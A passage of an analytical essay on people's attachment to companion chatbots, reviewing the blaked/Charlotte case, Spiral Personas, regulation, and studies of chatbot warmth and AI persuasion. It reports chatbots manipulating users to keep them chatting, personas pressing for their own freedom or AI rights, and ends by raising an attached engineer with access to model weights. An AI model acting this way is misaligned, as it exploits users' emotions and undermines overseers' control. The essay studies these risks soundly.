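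No trial will establish it in this case, because the family reached a mediated settlement, according to Talk 650 KSTE's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026). Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a review of court records up to 25 October 2026, found that the courts had dismissed the settled Character.AI cases that month and that no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. Florida and other states have sued OpenAI, but those claims too are still only allegations. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, mentions serious revenue problems as well as the lawsuits, so the litigation may not have caused the bankruptcy.

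blaked and Setzer used the same service, but blaked was an adult with a decade in the software industry who stopped within days. His account can't explain the death of a child, and the death doesn't show what would have happened to blaked had he continued.

### The ChatGPT personas of 2025

By 2025 some users were sharing their chatbot personas with others. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) searched hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts by hand and found a recurring pattern in which a user announces that ChatGPT has "awakened" and soon posts little except the persona's manifestos. These dwell on spirals, recursion and consciousness, which is why Lopez calls the characters Spiral Personas. The user may then share "seeds", prompts meant to bring out similar characters in other people's chats, and save "spores", files that describe a persona well enough to recreate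 it elsewhere.

Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April, mostly among users of GPT-4o. An update on 27 March seemed the most likely trigger. Users credited a feature that let ChatGPT remember past chats, but OpenAI released it on 10 April, after the rise had begun.

blaked's plan to export his chats and train another model on them was a plan for a spore, made two years early. Charlotte's replies had also raised the rights of AIs, a favourite subject of these personas. But blaked wanted her back for himself and never set out to recruit anyone.

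Lopez thought the strongest predictors of who was affected were heavy use of psychedelics or cannabis, mental illness, neurodivergence, brain injury and an interest in mysticism, and was surprised that romantic roleplay was not among them. Lopez based these impressions on people who posted, with no comparison group, so they can't be used to estimate anyone's risk. Those affected included successful developers and people who had once sneered at AI enthusiasts, as blaked had sneered at Lemoine. Most cases did not involve psychosis, and some looked harmless or even helpful.

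One commenter disputed the word "parasitic", arguing that people who believe they are helping trapped, sentient beings are misguided altruists, and that describing how the texts spread without describing what people believe is like explaining Christianity without its doctrines. Lopez answered that a host's good motives don't make a parasite harmless, and that the personas also inflated their users' sense of importance. The commenter better explains why people took part, but this doesn't settle whether they were harmed.

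Lopez also saw the personas' similar themes as possible evidence of what AIs want. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026) offers a simpler explanation, that models learn from overlapping text and users copy one another online. Since people were openly sharing prompts designed to produce these characters, copying must account for at least some of the resemblance. Lopez also noted that the stages varied a lot in timing and did not always come in the same order.

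### Attachment, dependence and delusion

People often treat attachment, dependence and delusional belief as one condition when they discuss these cases. Attachment is the kind of bond blaked described. Dependence means the user's mood or daily life has come to rely on the chatbot, so that stopping is painful or disruptive. A delusional belief is a false conviction that a person keeps despite good evidence against it. Ayrin loved Leo without believing he was real, and some of the GPT-4o protesters depended on the model as a work tool but did not love it.

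| Case | What the user knew | Who made the persona | State beforehand | What the chatbot said or asked for | Harm reported | How long, and what ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blaked | How the models work | He did, in one line | Depressed, after a breakup | Banter, then questions about her freedom | Distress, lost days | Days; a cold restart and a warning |
| Replika users | That it was an AI app | Company and user | Varied, often lonely | Affection and sex | Grief, distress | Often long; the company changed it |
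| Leibow | That it was a program | Characters from fiction | Not stated | Declarations of love | Worry about mental health | Months; predictable replies |
| Ayrin | That Leo was not real | She did, in four sentences | Sociable, husband abroad | Comfort, advice, sex | Money, hours, repeated grief | Under a year; flattery and new friends |
| Setzer | Not established in court | A character on Character.AI | Aged 14 | Disputed, never tried | His death; cause not decided in court | Ended with his death |
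| Spiral Persona users | Often believed it sentient | Mostly emerged in GPT-4o | Varied; some already vulnerable | Posts, prompts, AI rights | False beliefs, sometimes worse | Often months; obvious lies, loss of GPT-4o |
| Roose | That he was testing a chatbot | Microsoft | Working journalist | Love, and to leave his wife | No attachment | One conversation |

blaked's case is attachment, with the beginnings of dependence. He chatted for hours without a break, consoled Charlotte and felt guilty about her confinement. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an analysis by Laestadius and colleagues of 582 Reddit posts about Replika, which found that emotional dependence typically involved this kind of "role-taking", where users felt that the chatbot had needs they must attend to. But blaked's attachment lasted days, and he broke it off as soon as he decided to.

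Blaked knew what he was talking to. He came closest to delusion when he argued that Charlotte existed in the same sense he did, but this was more bad philosophy than a false belief about how the program worked, and he gave it up. He most resembles Leibow and Ayrin, who also knew what the chatbot was and also recovered. The resemblance may be partly because people who recover are easier to interview.

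### What companies and lawmakers have changed

Most of the changes protect children. In early 2023 Character.AI accepted users from the age of 13, or 16 in the European Union. In November 2025 it stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and then announced that it would verify ages and let adults have sexual conversations with ChatGPT. Allowing those conversations would make such a relationship easier to start for someone like Ayrin, who had enjoyed getting around the old rules.

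Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to tell users at the start of a conversation and every three hours afterwards that they are talking to a machine. A California law in force since January 2026 requires such a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. It also requires chatbots to remind users known to be minors to take breaks. Both states require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services.

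Disclosure did not always prevent attachment. By February 2023, Character.AI displayed "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" above every chat, and people still fell in love. The characters could also give the warning themselves. When Chow's magazine asked an imitation of the TikTok star Bella Poarch whether people became unhealthily dependent on it, it replied "100%", because they forgot that it wasn't human. blaked became attached to a chatbot without ever forgetting this.

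Charlotte lost track of blaked after half an hour, whereas ChatGPT can now draw on earlier conversations. This spares users like Ayrin the grief of losing their companion every week, but it also removes the kind of interruption that helped blaked end the attachment.

Regulators can also do harm when they interrupt a relationship. Italy's order was meant to protect minors, but the company's response to it hurt adults around the world. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) studies a similar conflict in China, where users who lost companions during the move to new national rules began making collective demands about how such relationships could continue.

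The notice New York requires every three hours comes closest to helping an adult who already knows they are talking to an AI. It would have contained nothing new for blaked. But he had complained that a chatbot never has to break off a conversation to answer the door, and the notice would at least have given him a moment to stop.

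## What studies show about attachment and persuasion

Personal accounts of falling for a chatbot leave out the people who got bored. Surveys and usage data include them, but the figures depend heavily on what counts as attachment.

### How common attachment is

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Platformer calculated that this came to 1.2 million people, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. Those users include people who only wanted help with tasks like writing an email, so the share is presumably much higher among people who talk to a chatbot for company.

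Looking for company from AI is far more common. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults, sampled to match the census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most of them used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. This is consistent with OpenAI's figure, since someone can ask a chatbot for comfort without missing it afterwards.

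Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, that a small group of heavy users accounted for much of the emotional use. They ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, looking for signs such as pet names and requests for support. They focused on ChatGPT's voice mode, comparing its heaviest users with a random sample of other users. In a survey of 4,076 users, though, only a minority of even the heavy users thought of ChatGPT as a friend.

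The same team ran a trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

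In the trial's best-known result, people who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But participants chose how long to talk instead of being randomly assigned a time, so it's unclear whether long conversations made people lonelier or lonelier people wanted to talk for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one made people more or less lonely.

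Surprisingly, people in the trial who were assigned to type became slightly more dependent than people assigned to speak, for the same time spent. Random assignment doesn't fully protect this comparison, because the voices led people to talk for longer and the researchers then adjusted for time. Text conversations in the trial were also more emotional. In ordinary ChatGPT use, however, Phang and colleagues had found most emotional signs three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. The two analyses counted the signs somewhat differently, but a likely reason for the contrast is that people who can choose do their work in text and chat by voice. The link between heavy use and loneliness could also be partly due to who chooses to use chatbots heavily.

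Some research supports the commenters who blamed loneliness for attachment to chatbots. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites research in which lonelier people felt more emotional connection to chatbots. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) tested many possible predictors of who would see human qualities in a companion chatbot. Apart from people's existing views of AI and robots, only a desire for social connection predicted this in both of its statistical models. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who had used companion chatbots before became more dependent on ChatGPT. These findings are all correlations, but they fit blaked's circumstances.

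### What a warmer chatbot does

After their survey, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to chatbots that differed in warmth. This was the experiment needed to address the dispute among blaked's readers.

They controlled the warmth from inside the model. As a language model processes text, it represents it as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers trained a list of numbers *v*, a steering vector, that pushes replies towards seeking a relationship, and added a multiple of it to the activations *h*:

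h′ = h + λv

The researchers changed the activations of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, and λ is the strength and direction of that change. Users can't talk a chatbot out of such a change as easily as they can talk it out of a prompt. At λ = 0 the model behaved normally. At λ = 1 it joked, showed emotion and described experiences it could not have had, and at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. Each of the 2,028 participants talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned emotional or political topics, and gave only some of the models access to earlier chats.

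People who talked to the warm versions were 6 points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended than people who talked to the cold ones, so attachment depends partly on the chatbot's design and not only on the user. Attachment peaked at a warmth setting of about λ = 0.5 and was lower at λ = 1, probably because people found that model too warm. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the median model released in 2025 was at about λ = 0.28, so making an ordinary chatbot somewhat warmer would probably increase attachment.

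The pleasure wore off sooner than the attachment. Participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Jon Leibow's boredom with Character.AI fits this decline. Sadness at parting rose over the month, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. For 23% of participants, it rose while enjoyment fell, which the researchers call a signal of dependency.

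They calculated that for every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would show this pattern. That is a difference of 4.3 percentage points, for instance from 21% to 25.3%. When they compared warm versions on emotional topics with cold versions on political ones, the figure was one in 11, or about 9 points. The pattern depends on the direction of two trends, so someone can show it without being clinically dependent. A month with a warm version had no detectable effect on emotional health or loneliness.

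Access to earlier chats made little difference to attachment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Hu and colleagues in which people who thought their companion was more personalised were also more attached to it. Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that personalisation may not be the cause. Among people whose model had no memory of them, those with a warm version still rated it 13 points more personalised. Warmth may create both the attachment and the impression that the chatbot knows the user. blaked was about to rebuild his career around giving Charlotte a better memory, but memory may have had little to do with why he liked her. Ayrin's problem was different, because she kept losing a shared history that already mattered to her.

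The trial also bears on blaked's argument that Charlotte existed as much as he did. After a month, users of the warm versions agreed 5 points more that AI is really conscious, though most participants still didn't believe it. A single conversation had no such effect. Like blaked, these users may have grown fond of a chatbot first and become more open to such ideas later, but the trial measured this belief only at the end, so it can't show which came first.

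These results came from only twenty sessions of five to ten minutes, or between 1 hour 40 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes of conversation in total. blaked could spend that long with Charlotte in one sitting. Participants also didn't choose or write their own character. The trial shows the direction in which warmth influences an average person, but not how strongly it might influence a devoted user.

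Companion apps can also keep people talking by making it awkward to leave. Julian De Freitas, who also studied the Replika update, examined this with colleagues in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). They had a GPT model play a human user on six apps, including Character.AI. After four replies, the simulated user said it was leaving, and the researchers recorded the app's next message. They did this 200 times for each app and sorted the manipulative replies into six types. Some replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, some pressed the user with questions, and some ignored the goodbye.

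Because the users were simulated, this shows what the apps write but not whether it works on people. Still, Charlotte's plaintive replies had held blaked's attention in a similar way. An app can produce such replies even if nobody designed them, since language models learn from fiction, which has many lovers who don't want to end a conversation.

### Whether understanding the technology protects people

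None of these studies tests blaked's claim that understanding language models gives weak protection against becoming attached to one. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, lists six studies of psychological and emotional dependence, and only one of them looked at technical savviness. *The User-In-Context Framework* states that people who understand chatbots as statistical language models respond to them differently, but the study it cites is from 2008, long before chatbots like Charlotte existed.

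Surveys disagree about how knowledge of AI relates to enthusiasm for it. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026) re-examines a 2025 claim that people who know less about AI are keener on it because it seems magical to them. If that is right, learning more about AI should make people less keen. But in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 200 people, those who rated their own AI literacy higher were more willing to seek out social AI for themselves, with a correlation of 0.37.

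*Addicted to AI?*, a survey of trainee teachers, suggests a way to reconcile these results. Overall, self-rated AI literacy was unrelated to dependency on AI. But trainees who rated themselves as more literate also trusted AI more, and once the researchers accounted for trust and social norms, literacy was linked to less dependency. Knowledge may protect people while the enthusiasm that often comes with it makes them more vulnerable, so that the two effects roughly cancel out. blaked had a lot of both knowledge and enthusiasm. The evidence is weak, though, because nearly all the trainees rated their own literacy close to the top of the scale. Impulsiveness and emotional attachment to AI were more strongly linked to dependency than trust was.

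Teaching people about AI could even backfire. Han measured the views of 23 learners before and after a course in programming and text mining that used ChatGPT. Afterwards they trusted ChatGPT more and attributed more human psychological qualities to it. This is weak evidence, because the study was small and had no comparison group. The course also gave the learners a lot of practice with ChatGPT, which isn't the same as teaching them how it works.

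A proper test would randomly assign who learns how language models work, because people who already know differ in too many other ways. Half the participants would learn how a model picks each word, what a context window is and why regenerating a reply gives a different answer. The rest would take an equally long course on something unrelated. The researchers would test the first group's knowledge with an exam instead of asking people how literate they feel. Then everyone would spend a month talking to a chatbot character of their choice. The course could borrow from the online lessons on the humanlike features of voice assistants developed for *The impact of persuasion literacy training on anthropomorphization, privacy, and self-determined interactions* (2025).

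Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose that 25% of untrained people come to miss a chatbot more while enjoying it less, and that training cuts this to 20%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090 people.

The total is about 2,200, slightly more than Kirk and colleagues recruited. The trial should also measure affection separately from belief in the chatbot's mind, because a course could easily correct the belief without changing the affection.

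### What arguments can change

Research on persuasion mostly measures whether a conversation changes a person's opinion on a topic or gets them to do something small. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and "manipulation" for bypassing that process by deceiving them. Most of the experiments test persuasion in this sense, although the reasons given are not always true.

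AI is now very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) matched 6,923 people in Britain with either a human or an AI persuader, without telling them which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. Compared with a chat about something neutral, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it 4.6 points further than they did.

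In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

The debaters lost because they couldn't type as fast as the AI, which made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages to match the debaters, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had since had extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Charlotte won blaked over very differently, with sarcasm and questions.

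Most of the effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. But an attached user comes back every day, and nobody has measured how repeated persuasion affects such users.

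*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the closest study. It randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

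The covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to arise, so its users probably met far fewer arguments, and its results don't show that hiding persuasion makes it weak. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments overstate the danger to democracy because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that the effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. This point is strong for politics but much weaker for companion chatbots, whose users seek out the conversation and may stay for hours.

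Warnings reduced persuasion in some experiments. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Telling them it was trying to persuade them made it less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also found a protective effect.

Other experiments are less encouraging. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested a chatbot that argues people out of conspiracy theories. Warning people beforehand that it would try to persuade them did not detectably reduce its effect, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate reduction. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose an e-book to keep, and 61.2% picked a sponsored one when the chatbot was free to promote it. Even when researchers warned people and labelled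 the sponsored books, the chatbot still led many more people to choose them than ordinary product placement did.

A warning about persuasion gives people a reason to distrust an argument, but blaked's affection for Charlotte didn't rest on one.

### Whether attachment makes people act

None of these experiments measures what someone would do for a chatbot they love. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the persuaders in their study were strangers to the people they talked to. Participants in Velez and colleagues' experiment spent eight weeks with one chatbot, but it argued about economic policy and asked for nothing for itself. In the donation experiment, participants could give up at most £1.

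Changes in people's opinions also don't reliably predict what they will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg and other researchers measured both attitudes and behaviour, including whether people signed petitions and donated money. They found that the effects on the two could be unrelated. Packing a conversation with information, which works so well for changing opinions, was less effective at getting people to act. An AI that wins debates therefore wouldn't necessarily be able to get a researcher to copy a file.

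It isn't obvious that attachment would make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which all participants debated a language model, but some thought it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more. Someone who comes to see a chatbot as a person might therefore argue back more and be harder to persuade. But people also give in to those they love for reasons other than losing an argument.

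Some studies come close to examining attachment and persuasion together. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the AI was told to build rapport while pushing a fixed answer, and was allowed to lie. But it had at most five minutes, which is hardly enough time to form a bond.

Kirk and colleagues' trial measured reliance by combining wanting to discuss problems with the AI, acting on its advice and using information from it. Reliance was 2.7 points higher with the warm versions, and 8.6 points higher when people discussed emotional topics instead of politics. Warmth alone therefore had a small effect on reliance, but we can't tell from the combined score how much of the increase came from people acting on the AI's advice.

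Participants could also spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. This is the only result in this section in which people gave up their time for a chatbot's sake, or perhaps for their own. Those who said goodbye were much sadder about parting than those who didn't. But averaged across all versions, participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to warm chatbots than to cold ones, so liking and politeness may both have played a part.

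An experiment could test the link directly. After a month with a warm or a cold chatbot, each participant would receive the same request, worded identically, to give up part of a real bonus. For half of them it would come from the chatbot they knew and for the rest from an unfamiliar one with the same level of warmth. If *G* is the average amount given, the extra influence that comes from a bond with a warm chatbot is

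(G_warm, familiar − G_warm, unfamiliar) − (G_cold, familiar − G_cold, unfamiliar).

The first comparison controls for warm wording, and the second controls for being used to a chatbot. Researchers could make the request progressively harder to justify, from a donation to charity to a payment that keeps the chatbot running. They could not ethically ask anyone to betray an employer, so the experiment would not test the case of an engineer with access to a model's weights.
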